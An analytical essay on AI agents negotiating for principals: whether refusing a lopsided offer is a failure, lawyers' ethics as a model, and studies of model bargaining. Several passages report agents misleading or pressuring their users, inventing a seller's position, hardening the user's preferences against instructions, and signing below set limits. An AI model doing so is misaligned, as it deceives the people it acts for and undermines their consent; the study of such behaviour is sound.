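The Center on Long-Term Risk favours "safe Pareto improvements", which reduce the damage from a clash without requiring the sides to agree on what is fair. For example, two AIs could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda describes a version that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. In the 60–60 case, each would get at least 40. Agents may demand more once clashes do less damage, so each side needs assurance that the arrangement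 hasn't raised the other's demands.

### The agent, the pair or the people who deployed them

The contributor's agent divides by contribution, and the needy company's agent divides by need. Either would have reached a deal with a partner that shared its norm, so in that sense the failure belongs to the pair.

Whether an agent is labelled a failure then depends heavily on its partners. Suppose the contributor's agent insists on 60 in each of 100 test negotiations. If 80 of its partners divide by contribution and 20 by need, it fails 20 times and earns 48 on average. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent fails 80 times and earns 12 on average.

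An agent that accepts either norm never fails. It averages 56 in the first test and 44 in the second, so with these partners it is the better negotiator. But once partners learn that it will take 40, even those that divide by contribution have a reason to offer 40. It then averages 40, less than the 48 that the rigid agent earned in the first test, and its failure count is still 0. The label therefore depends on both how common the agent's norm is among its partners and how easily the agent gives up its principal's claim.

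The companies could have prevented the dispute by agreeing on a norm or an arbitrator before they deployed their agents. They could also have agreed to toss a coin between 60–40 and 40–60, which would give each side 50 on average and lose none of the total. But a coin toss rewards exaggeration. If one side claimed 90 and the other 60, the toss would be between 90–10 and 40–60, and the side that exaggerated would average 65. The companies would need to limit or check the claims first.

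The companies bear more responsibility if they could have foreseen the dispute. Two firms that trade every month can agree in advance on a procedure for resolving disputes. Firms whose agents meet for the first time on an online marketplace can't easily do that, and the marketplace's operator is better placed to provide a procedure.

An individual agent can also be at fault. Suppose both sides have refused 40, their claims are fixed, and the needy company's agent proposes a fair coin toss, which both agents have the authority to accept. If the contributor's agent refuses and has nothing to gain in later negotiations, it turns down an average of 50 and gets nothing. The evaluator can blame that agent for rejecting the coin toss, even if its original claim to 60 was reasonable.

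## What changes when the agent refuses on someone else's behalf?

In most ultimatum experiments, a responder who refuses an offer gives up her own money, whereas an AI agent that refuses the 90–10 offer gives up its principal's money. If the agent refuses because the split is unfair, the principal loses money over a standard of fairness that the principal may not share. If the principal asked for the refusal, the agent can be right to refuse even when the agent itself sees no reason to.

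An agent acting for a principal may have permission to discuss terms but not to sign, or to sign only above a certain figure. It is easier to overlook whether the agent has permission to refuse, but turning down an offer that is about to expire is as final as signing it.

The agent may also know less than its principal about what a deal is worth. If it has to estimate the contract's costs, it can get them wrong.

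### Four instructions for the same offer

If the principal told the agent to sign nothing below 30, refusing an offer of 10 wrongs nobody in the negotiation. The principal loses 10, but it chose that risk. The proposer loses 90 that it had no right to, and it could have kept 70 by offering 30. Accepting would wrong the principal by committing it to terms it had ruled out. It could also wrong the proposer, who might spend money on a contract that the principal then disowns.

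The floor itself may be a mistake. If proposers in this market never offer more than 20, a floor of 30 guarantees an impasse. That is a cooperation failure, but the principal caused it. A good agent would report that the floor is blocking every deal. It shouldn't quietly sign at 10, because the principal may have unstated reasons for the floor. For example, the principal's other customers might demand the same low price if they heard about the contract.

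Suppose the principal wants any deal above 0. Refusing an offer of 10 wrongs the principal, even if other users of the same model later get better offers, and accepting it wrongs nobody. The agent can still ask for more if that doesn't put the 10 at risk. If it does, the agent has to consider what the instruction meant. Asking may get more on average, but a principal who will take anything above 0 may not be able to afford to end up with nothing.

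If the principal said nothing, the agent has to work out what it would want. Most principals would presumably rather have 10 than 0, so refusing merely because the split is unfair would usually wrong them. But accepting can also wrong the principal if the contract carries a cost that the agent doesn't know about. Suppose there is a probability h of an extra cost of 30, which would turn the gain of 10 into a loss of 20. On average, accepting is worth

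10(1 − h) − 20h = 10 − 30h,

which is above 0 only if h is below one third. If the offer were 50, the same cost would still leave the principal 20 ahead, and the agent could accept without worrying about it. A lopsided offer leaves little room for error, so a cautious agent can have a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with fairness.

Suppose the principal could answer a question before the offer expires. If asking is little trouble, both refusing and accepting without asking wrong the principal, because the agent takes a decision that the principal was available to make. If the principal knows whether the extra cost exists, an agent that asks will sign only when it doesn't, which is worth 10(1 − h) minus whatever the principal loses by being interrupted. With h at 10%, asking is worth 9 before subtracting that loss and accepting without asking is worth 7, so the agent should ask if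 the loss is less than 2. With h at one third, accepting without asking is worth nothing on average, and asking is worth almost 7 before the same subtraction. An agent that handles thousands of small contracts can't ask about each one, so its principal needs to give it standing instructions, such as a floor.

### What lawyers may not decide for their clients

Lawyers have long negotiated with other people's money, and their professional rules cover these cases. Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adapt, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). The lawyer has implied authority to take other steps that the representation requires.

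A lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, according to the ABA's comment on Rule 1.4, which the New Hampshire Judicial Branch reprints in *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*. The lawyer needn't pass on the offer if the client has already indicated that it would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it, according to the full list of exceptions in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' copy of the comment.

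By this standard, an agent whose principal set a floor of 30 may refuse 10 without asking, and an agent whose principal wants any deal may accept it. If the principal said nothing, the agent may neither refuse nor accept. A lawyer without instructions can't rely on a personal view of what is good for the client either. New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers* quotes a 1988 opinion in which a New York bar committee rejected the idea that the lawyer first decides whether an offer is in the client's best interests. A lawyer who found a 90–10 offer insulting would still have to pass it on to the client.

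Lawyers have more freedom over tactics. In an example from LawShelf, a teaching site, a lawyer is on the phone with an opponent who is about to leave on a trip. The lawyer may choose a negotiating strategy without first calling the client, but must report back promptly. Similarly, an AI agent could counter with 40 on its own judgment but leave the final decision on an expiring offer of 10 to its principal.

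A lawyer's duty to report carries over especially well to AI agents, because software can easily keep a record of refused offers. Under the version of Rule 1.4 that the D.C. Bar publishes, lawyers should keep clients informed even after clients have delegated authority to them. Principals who see that their minimum terms have blocked 40 offers in a row can lower them.

The comparison with lawyers fails when an offer expires before the principal can reply. A client who turns down a settlement usually still has a lawsuit, and may win at trial or receive another offer, but a principal whose agent lets the 90–10 offer lapse gets nothing. The agent could try to accept subject to the principal's approval, but if the proposer won't allow that, the rule that the principal decides doesn't help the agent choose. Lawyers also handle few enough offers to report each one separately, and they can lose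 their licence if they ignore a client's wishes. AI agents aren't licensed, so the principal has to rely on testing and on whoever built or operates the agent.

### When signing is the failure

A floor protects the principal only if the agent keeps to it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested whether language models do. In their negotiations, the seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer had a highest one, and neither knew the other's. The researchers presented these prices as hard limits in the prompts and instructed the models to check every decision against them. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds, though either could quit. They made, accepted and rejected offers through formal commands, separate from their chat messages, so the software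 could tell binding offers from casual mentions of a price.

In 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods, five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller, against one another and against themselves. In a third of these, the lowest price the seller could accept was above the highest the buyer could pay, so any sale would have broken at least one side's limit.

Bergemann and colleagues describe accepting losing deals as a systematic failure of general-purpose models, but it was rare in their own tournament. When a worthwhile deal existed, every model agreed to a losing price less than 1% of the time. When none existed, buyers did so at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers between 0% and 2.3%. But a model that refuses losing deals with most opponents can still give way to a tough one. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and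 Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time.

Training can make this worse. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model had held with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 in a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for their results. A worthwhile deal earned a reward equal to the model's share of the gains. Walking away earned 0, and so did a deal that broke the model's limit. (The models also earned rewards for using the commands properly and making consistent offers.)

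The table shows some of the results against GPT-4.1.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the gains as a buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| How often the smaller model sold at a loss when no worthwhile deal existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| How often the larger model made a sale when a worthwhile deal existed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

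The models learned to hold out for good terms through imitation, then to close deals through reinforcement learning. After training, the smaller model sold at a loss 6.5% of the time against o3-mini, which it hadn't practised with, compared with 4% before any training. The larger model did so at most 0.25% of the time, so this kind of reward doesn't always have that effect. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for breaking the agent's price limit. Without one, an agent told not to sell below 30 scores the same for selling at 10 as for refusing, and a habit of signing earns it rewards in other negotiations.

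More refusals didn't always benefit the principal, though. After imitation, the smaller model's rate of sales to GPT-4.1 fell by about 10 percentage points, but its share of the gains from each sale rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, so its principal gained more overall. The larger model lost about half of its sales, and getting a higher share of the gains from each remaining sale didn't make up for the loss. Its share of all the available gains fell from roughly 38% to at most about 34%.

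### What the principal hears

Asking the principal works only if the agent describes the offer accurately. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared matched negotiations in which the agent could or couldn't consult a user. They tested eight models in seven games, including a two-player negotiation over how to split $100, for a total of 11,200 runs. Agents without a user received a written description of the user's preferences. Agents with a user, played by another language model, discussed the goals at the start, could ask questions during the talks, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal.

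Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain depended on what the user told them. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", and about half remained when the user engaged only in the opening discussion.

In 14.3% of runs, agents misled or unfairly pressured their users. Most often they misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In one run, an agent pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate varied by model, from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

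An agent that misreports the negotiation undermines its principal's consent. If the proposer has hinted that it might offer 30, and the agent tells its principal that 10 is final, the principal approves a deal it might have turned down. If the agent invents a rival buyer who will pay 40, the principal may refuse 10 and end up with nothing. In both cases the agent is to blame for the decision, even though the principal made it.

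In a follow-up with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the consent step. The rate at which agents misled or pressured users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and payouts barely changed. Asking for consent is one of the main times an agent describes the deal, so removing that step also removes a chance to misdescribe it. The drop therefore doesn't show that users are better off without a veto. Letting users read the negotiation transcript didn't lower the rate, although it did let them check what their agents told them.

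Agents with a user were also more likely to present the user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. Pan and colleagues call this **preference hardening**, and it rose from 2.9% of runs to 17.4%. One user had described a figure as a target, not a minimum, and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues reported preference hardening separately from misaligned behaviour because it can be a legitimate negotiating tactic.

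Legal ethics partly supports that decision. Todd's ethics column for the D.C. Bar explains that lawyers may not knowingly make false statements of material fact to outsiders, but what a party says it would settle for doesn't ordinarily count as a statement of material fact. Negotiators expect some bluffing about limits. But this only answers a complaint from the counterparty. The agent in the example also disobeyed its own user, and leaving preference hardening out of the misbehaviour count hides this.

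When an agent overstates its principal's minimum, the harm depends on whether it then refuses a deal the principal would accept. Suppose the principal would like 30 but would take 10, and the agent claims that the minimum is 30. If the proposer stays at 10 and the agent accepts, the bluff does the principal little harm. But an agent that refuses 10 to keep up the bluff is enforcing a minimum the principal never set. Preference hardening was only weakly related to payouts in these games, so there is little evidence that the gains justify this risk.

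These findings come from simulated users, and real users might notice more or put up with more. A language model classified the negotiations. Pan and colleagues chose that model by comparing several candidates' labels with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations.

### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded on behalf of real people and could not consult them. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with one another on the company's chat system and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees later exchanged the goods. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world.

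One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price may have been reasonable, but a second snowboard is usually worth much less to someone than the first. The agent didn't know he had one, and asking him might have prevented the purchase.

The employees were also poor judges of how well their agents had served them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and, in two of them, randomly assigned some employees a weaker model. Across all four, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker model had got them. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that its agent made the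 right decisions.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how likely its items were to sell or on what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. This suggests that a principal who wants its agent to turn down low offers should give it a figure, not just an instruction to be tough.

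The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, which probably made the market friendlier than most. Anthropic's comparisons also mainly cover completed deals, so they provide little evidence on whether the agents refused the right offers.

### The proposer and everyone else

If the principal's instructions are enough to excuse refusing the 90–10 offer, the proposer and third parties have no say, although the proposer loses far more than the principal. If the contract supplies a clinic, as in the earlier example, a failed deal harms the patients just as much whether the agent refused out of loyalty or on a whim.

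The proposer's complaint is easier to answer. It had no claim to a contract on those terms, and it could have offered 30. It also has its own agent to protect its interests. If every agent also had to protect the other side, no principal could rely on its own agent. But loyalty doesn't excuse dishonesty. The Massachusetts version of the lawyers' rules, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2*, forbids a lawyer from helping a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Likewise, a principal's order doesn't excuse an agent that keeps refusing so that the principal can stall the proposer while stealing its designs.

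This reply doesn't work for the patients, who have no agent in the talks and no way to improve the offer. A floor of 30 gives them no reason to accept their loss. But if agents overrode their principals whenever an impasse would hurt a third party, proposers would have an incentive to exaggerate or invent such harm.

The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* explains that a lawyer doesn't always have to do what the client directs and may withdraw if they can't resolve a fundamental disagreement, but the client still decides whether to settle. Withdrawing can help when a client wants the lawyer to do something harmful, because the lawyer then takes no part in it. In the clinic's case, the harm comes from not signing, so an agent that withdraws leaves the clinic without supplies, just as an agent that refuses does.

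The agent can still tell its principal about the patients before the offer expires. If the principal knows about them and insists on 30 anyway, it bears the main responsibility for the harm. If the agent knew about the patients, had time to ask, and refused without mentioning them, it shares the blame, even though it followed its instructions exactly.

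## What do language models do when offered a lopsided deal?

Some language models say they would take almost any offer, and others hold out for half. In the experiments published so far, refusals depend heavily on the sum at stake, the character the prompt gives the model, and the mood experimenters induce. Changes in bargaining power, which should matter to a strategic negotiator, made little consistent difference. These refusals look more like sensitivity to wording than deliberate deterrence, but nearly all the evidence comes from small or old models.

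### The smallest share six models would accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the lowest share they would accept in a one-off ultimatum game. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a person. They asked each model every version of the question 50 times, or 100 times in early runs, starting a new conversation each time.

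The last two columns of the table come from a straight line that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to each model's answers.

| Model | Average lowest share | At $10 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.23% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32 billion) | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 36% | 43% | 29% |
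| Mistral (7 billion) | 47% | 46% | 47% |

On these averages, GPT-5 mini would accept the 90–10 offer and Mistral would refuse it, whatever the stake. Gemma and DeepSeek would turn down $1 out of $10 but accept $1,000 out of $10,000, and the larger Llama would do the reverse.

People also refuse less often as the sum grows, so a falling threshold could be a human habit. Deterrence doesn't easily explain it, because the cost of refusing and the later gains from it both grow in proportion to the contract. A negotiator with good reason to refuse a tenth of $10 has the same reason to refuse a tenth of $10,000. Small deals may recur more often than large ones, which would make deterrence more worthwhile for them, but the prompts didn't mention any later deals.

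The thresholds also changed with who was playing, but not in a consistent direction. When the proposer was a human instead of an AI, the smaller Llama's threshold rose by 13 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 6, but the larger Llama's fell by 15. When the model was advising a person instead of playing for itself, the smaller Llama's threshold rose by 30 points, but DeepSeek's fell by 11 and the larger Llama's by 10. The other three models' thresholds moved by less than 4 points in either case.

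The larger Llama gave the strangest answers. When it played for itself against another AI, its threshold rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. In the other three arrangements, the threshold fell from about 7% to almost zero. So with $10,000 at stake, it would refuse a 90–10 split from an AI but accept the same split from a person.

Part of this may come from how Araujo and Uhlig phrased the questions. A person asking for advice wanted to know the lowest share "that I should accept", while a model playing for itself had to give the lowest share "that you would accept". "Should" may prompt an answer about what is proper, regardless of who gets the money. The models also only named a threshold and never had to turn down an actual offer. A negotiator who expects the proposer to hear its minimum has a reason to name a high one, and might still accept 10 if offered it.

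Five of the six models were small enough to run on a consumer notebook, and the Mistral version tested is several generations old. GPT-5 mini, the newest, came closest to the textbook answer. That might mean newer models refuse less, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Refusals that follow the character

In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) tested actual refusals by offering 17 open models €8 out of €40, twice the share in a 90–10 split. Each model took on one of five personalities, based on research into the selfish core shared by traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

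The most considerate personality, which put fairness and cooperation above personal gain, refused 31% of the time. The middle one, which balanced its own interests against other people's, refused 8% of the time. The most ruthless refused 25% of the time.

Human responders in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' samples showed a similar U shape, with both the fair-minded and the spiteful holding out for more. But the models' U shape may come from their prompts, which told one personality to care about fairness and another that it might enjoy other people's suffering. The result should still worry anyone who wants a tough negotiator. A principal who tells its agent to be ruthless presumably wants more money, yet the ruthless personality gave up €8 about three times as often as the moderate one.

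Overall, the models accepted 80.4% of the time, almost exactly the 81.0% that Ferraz and colleagues give for people. The match is misleading. Five of the models accepted every time, whatever their personality, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only about 20% of the time. Five models refused more often than not when playing the most considerate personality. (The study can't establish whether the models responded to personality as people do, because it describes the human pattern in both directions: in some passages selfish people accept unfair offers more often, and in others less often.)

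These refusals weren't random. Ferraz and colleagues ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and acceptance rates differed by only about five percentage points on average. Araujo and Uhlig also found that most models gave much the same answer each time they saw the same prompt. Repeating one prompt a thousand times therefore measures precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but it is a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same offer worded differently.

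In their review of earlier work, Albayaydh and Zhao report that models tend to reject low offers unless explicitly told to act as purely rational maximisers, though this varies by model and prompt. Following such an instruction isn't a fault, but it means that a refusal in a test may depend on a sentence the evaluator included or left out without much thought.

### Refusals that follow the mood

A principal may have reasons for choosing its agent's character, but hardly anyone would want a refusal to depend on whether the agent is sad. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether sadness affects language models' refusals. The models responded to every whole-dollar offer below half of a sum between $5 and $15.

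Tak and colleagues induced emotions either by describing the emotion in the prompt, or by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Sadness and disgust made most of the models refuse unfair offers more often, as earlier experiments had found in people. One version of Olmo 3, a small open model, showed weak or opposite effects. The reported effect sizes are standardised, so they show the direction of the shift but not how many extra deals a sad agent would lose.

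Sadness doesn't change what the agent gets by refusing or what the proposer will offer next, so the extra refusals have no strategic purpose. The second method also changes refusals without changing the prompt, so some apparent sensitivity to wording may be sensitivity to the internal state the wording produces.

In other tasks, such as choosing between a gamble and a guaranteed payment, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering came closer to maximising their average payoff. But they could also be more susceptible to induced emotion, because they could reason from the emotion to a choice that suited it. A proposer's insulting message might influence an agent in the same way, though Tak and colleagues didn't test that.

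### Bargaining power that changes little

A strategic negotiator should hold out longer when its position is stronger. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for this behavior in language models negotiating over a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so a sale created a surplus of $10,000. At a price of $226,000, the buyer would get 90% of the surplus and the seller 10%.

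Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself. Human pairs in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, an equal split. When the models negotiated in ordinary language, the median price for two of them was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini, close to a 90–10 split in the buyer's favor, and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. As sellers, three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, although they were instructed not to.

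Shah and colleagues then changed the story to make the seller strong or weak. A strong seller had many interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak seller had to sell during a recession. Some prompts also described the house and gave the prices of similar houses nearby. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Strong seller, house described | Weak seller, house described | Strong seller, no description | Weak seller, no description |
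|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235 | 235 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235 | 225 | 225 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the strong and weak sellers got exactly the same price. In the eighth, the weak seller got $8,700 more. Describing the house raised GPT-4.1 mini's price by $7,500 for both sellers, so background that favored neither seller mattered more than which seller could wait. Buyers' power had slightly more effect, but not reliably in the expected direction. Strong buyers paid less than weak ones in two comparisons, more in two, and the same in four.

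Shah and colleagues also measured rigidity, on a scale from 0 for an agent that concedes steadily to 1 for one that makes all its concessions in a brief burst. GPT-4.1 nano was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54) if the house was described, but this reversed without the description (0.24 when strong, 0.74 when weak). These scores are weaker evidence than the prices because they come from fitting a curve with four adjustable parameters to negotiations of only about five turns.

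The prompts may have made the models look worse than they are. The strong and weak sellers had the same stated minimum of $225,000, and the buyers' prompts named $225,000 as a target price. A model that opens at $225,000 may be following its prompt. The experiment suggests that explicit figures affect models more than a description of someone's circumstances does, but it doesn't establish that models can't use a strong alternative. If another buyer had offered the seller $232,000, the models might well have responded, since the voters in Ali's three-party game rejected every plan that would have left their group below a stated fallback.

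### What the experiments haven't varied

To test whether a model refuses in order to deter, an experimenter would keep the offer at 90–10 and change only what the refusal could achieve. The experimenter would vary whether the proposer returns next month or never, whether other proposers hear of the refusal, and whether the proposer has someone else to deal with. A short search found no such experiment with language models and no ultimatum-game results for the frontier models of 2026.

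Two studies come close to testing the effect of repetition. In one, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a refusal led to another offer, for up to five rounds, and both sides got nothing if they never agreed. Refusing in this game is hard bargaining, because the later offers split the same $10. The limit was always five rounds, so the 2,700 games can't show whether models refuse more when they have more chances left.

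Yadav and colleagues told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and the agents almost always chose a matching strategy. Pairs of fair agents always agreed, nearly always on the first offer. Pairs of greedy agents usually needed more rounds but agreed 94% of the time.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a ten-round ultimatum game between 300 pairs of simulated people, whose profiles came from an international survey of values. In a single-round version, proposers offered 41% on average, and responders were much more likely to reject low offers. Both these results and how play changed over the ten rounds resembled experiments with people. This is evidence that the simulation imitates people well, but an agent could do that without its refusals being aimed at getting a better next offer.

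The newest models may not handle leverage as badly as GPT-4.1 nano. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, GPT-5.2 bargained hard and succeeded.

### Why do models refuse?

A model **recalling textbook game theory** would have thresholds near zero whatever the stakes, as GPT-5 mini did. Models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment often justified their minimal offers by backward induction. But a model that worked out the payoffs for itself would give the same answers. Researchers could distinguish recall from calculation by changing the game so that the memorised answer is wrong, for example by giving the responder an outside option of 25.

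**Imitation of human fairness** fits the thresholds of 20% or more at low stakes, and the way they fall in Gemma and DeepSeek as the stakes rise. It could also explain the effects of emotion, which Tak and colleagues suggest may be so consistent because the models' training data describe the human experiments. Imitation doesn't easily explain why the larger Llama demanded a greater share of $10,000 than of $10 when it faced another AI.

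Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the reasons models gave that copying results from the experimental literature plays little or no part in the models' behaviour. But they also warn that such reasons don't reliably show that an offer came from coherent optimisation. The same doubt applies to their conclusion about copying, because a model can copy a pattern without mentioning it.

Some models gave reasons that were plainly wrong, such as calling the ultimatum game zero-sum, although both players can end up with nothing, or recommending tit-for-tat in a game with only one round. Many appealed to fairness even though their offers moved away from an equal split when the stakes or the opponent changed. An agent that says it refused 10 to discourage low offers may likewise be giving an explanation that only sounds suitable. To check, an evaluator would have to test whether the agent still refuses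 when refusing could not discourage anyone.

**Training towards agreeableness** could explain why some models rarely refuse. Developers train models on human ratings to make them helpful and polite, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this can make them too accommodating. As proposers, the smaller Llama gave away 68% on average and Mistral 62%, and models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Yadav and colleagues also suspect that this training is why their greedy agents got less than greedy people would be expected to get. Neither study compared the same model before and after the training, which would test the explanation more directly.

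Agreeableness can't explain a refusal, though, unless the training also teaches models to object to unfairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) offers some support for this. In a game where players could pay to punish an unfair split, four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed roughly level up to 20–10. The cost of punishing also affected their choices less than it affected people's. This looks more like a rule that unequal splits are wrong than a calculation of what punishment is worth. However, paying to punish differs from turning down one's own share, so these models might still accept a 90–10 offer.

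**Strategic reasoning** should make refusals depend on what refusing can achieve. In a single private game, the lowest acceptable offer should then be near zero, which again fits GPT-5 mini. Strategic reasoning doesn't fit models that refuse more when they are sad, or whose asking price stays the same whether or not they can easily wait.

Refusing a low offer could be justified for a widely used model even in a private game, because its copies share a reputation, but only if proposers can predict the refusals. The lowest offer the larger Llama would accept ranged from almost nothing to about half, depending on the stakes and on who was playing. A proposer who studied that model would learn to describe the deal in whichever way gets a low offer accepted.

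Mistral's demand for about half would deter lopsided offers better if it were consistent, even if the model had only picked it up from human writing. But its individual answers varied considerably, so a proposer couldn't rely on the average.

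## Can a fixed failure label be defended?

A language model's refusal of a 90–10 offer may depend on the stakes, its assigned character or its induced mood, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. An evaluator could ignore the reasons and count every refusal of a profitable offer as a failure. This fixed label is defensible if the evaluator settled the relevant facts when writing the scenario. It is also defensible for a few kinds of refusal that are hardly ever justified, but refusing a lopsided deal isn't one of them.

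### The case for fixed labels

A fixed failure label can save evaluators time. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament had 15,000 negotiations, and a person who spent five minutes judging each one would need 1,250 hours. A program can count refusals almost instantly, but it can apply some context-dependent criteria just as fast. If the evaluator wrote a floor of 30 into the agent's instructions, the program only has to compare the offer with the floor. A fixed label therefore saves a lot of time only when the alternative is to have someone judge whether each refusal was reasonable.

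A fixed label also makes models easier to compare, because the same rule applies to all of them. If another language model judges the refusals, replacing that judge with a newer one can change an agent's score even though the agent hasn't changed.

A fixed label is also hard for developers to argue away afterwards. A developer whose model refused an offer of 10 can nearly always find an excuse, perhaps that the proposer would have come back or that other proposers would have heard about the refusal. If the evaluator announces the rule in advance and allows no exceptions, these excuses can't change the label.

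The label will be wrong about some refusals, but it can still rank models correctly, for instance when the same share of every model's refusals is justified. If that share is one fifth, a model with 30 refusals has 24 unjustified ones and a model with 10 has 8, so the label puts them in the right order.

An evaluator can bring the share of justified refusals close to 0 by specifying in the scenario that the outside option is 0, that the principal wants any gain, that the offer is final, and that nobody will hear of the refusal or could have predicted it. The strongest defence of a fixed label is that the scenario already specifies the circumstances, so the label doesn't need to depend on them.

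### Two models and 100 offers

The label can mislead when the share of justified refusals differs between models. In this invented example, two models face the same 100 lopsided offers. In 25 of them, the principal has told the agent to sign nothing below 30, and the offer is 10. In the other 75, nothing in the scenario justifies refusing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30 | 10 |
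| Refusals that the scenario's facts justify | 25 | 0 |
| Failures under the fixed label | 30 | 10 |
| Failures if only unjustified refusals count | 5 | 10 |
| Contracts signed below the principal's floor | 0 | 25 |
| Failures if those contracts count too | 5 | 35 |

B ranks better under the fixed label, with 10 failures to A's 30. A label that uses the facts reduces A's count to 5 and leaves B's at 10, because none of B's refusals is justified, so A ranks better. The ranking flips once more than two thirds of A's refusals are justified.

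B also signed all 25 contracts that its principal had ruled out, and the fixed label counts these as successes. (If the facts had only permitted a refusal, as when holding out is a reasonable gamble, B's acceptances might have been fine too.)

A larger test wouldn't correct the fixed label. With 100 offers, the gap between 30 and 10 is already too big to be due to chance, and more offers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The gap between 5 and 10 could easily be due to chance, so establishing that A is better with the label that uses the facts would take more offers.

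Dropping the 25 scenarios with a floor would correct the ranking, because A would then have 5 failures under the fixed label and B would have 10. But the test would no longer show that B ignores its principal's instructions, and a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

### What training against the label could teach

Developers may use a test's labels to train their models. Suppose a developer subtracts 20 from an agent's reward each time it refuses an offer. If the agent's outside option is 25 and the offer is 10, accepting earns a reward of 10 and refusing earns 25 − 20 = 5. The agent learns to accept, which leaves its principal 15 worse off. With a penalty of F and an outside option of b, it will accept any offer above b − F.

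Training towards agreeableness may already push models this way. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest, as a possible explanation they have not proven, that it may lead agents to concede too early.

An agent discouraged from reaching impasses can still bargain hard. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer whose reward rose as the price fell. It earned 0 if the talks failed and was penalized if it went over budget. The buyer stopped overspending within a few rounds of training. It then pushed so hard for low prices that it lost many deals, until it learned to accept a moderate gain over a likely impasse. By the end of training, it closed about 90% of its negotiations and still obtained low prices.

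Unlike a fixed penalty for refusing, this reward never made a losing deal worthwhile, because it penalized the buyer only for the gain it missed by not reaching a deal.

Being accommodating may not even reduce the number of impasses. Of the five models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the one that was most cautious and quickest to concede got the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals as a buyer. The most successful model opened with aggressive demands and then conceded enough to close. A label that counts every declined offer as a failure, and not just talks that end in an impasse, could penalize a model for the haggling that gets it deals.

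An agent can also get good results while habitually conceding, as GPT-4o did in the chip-trading game. Qian and colleagues warn that others can exploit agents that concede too readily, and that an evaluation comparing only outcomes can miss this.

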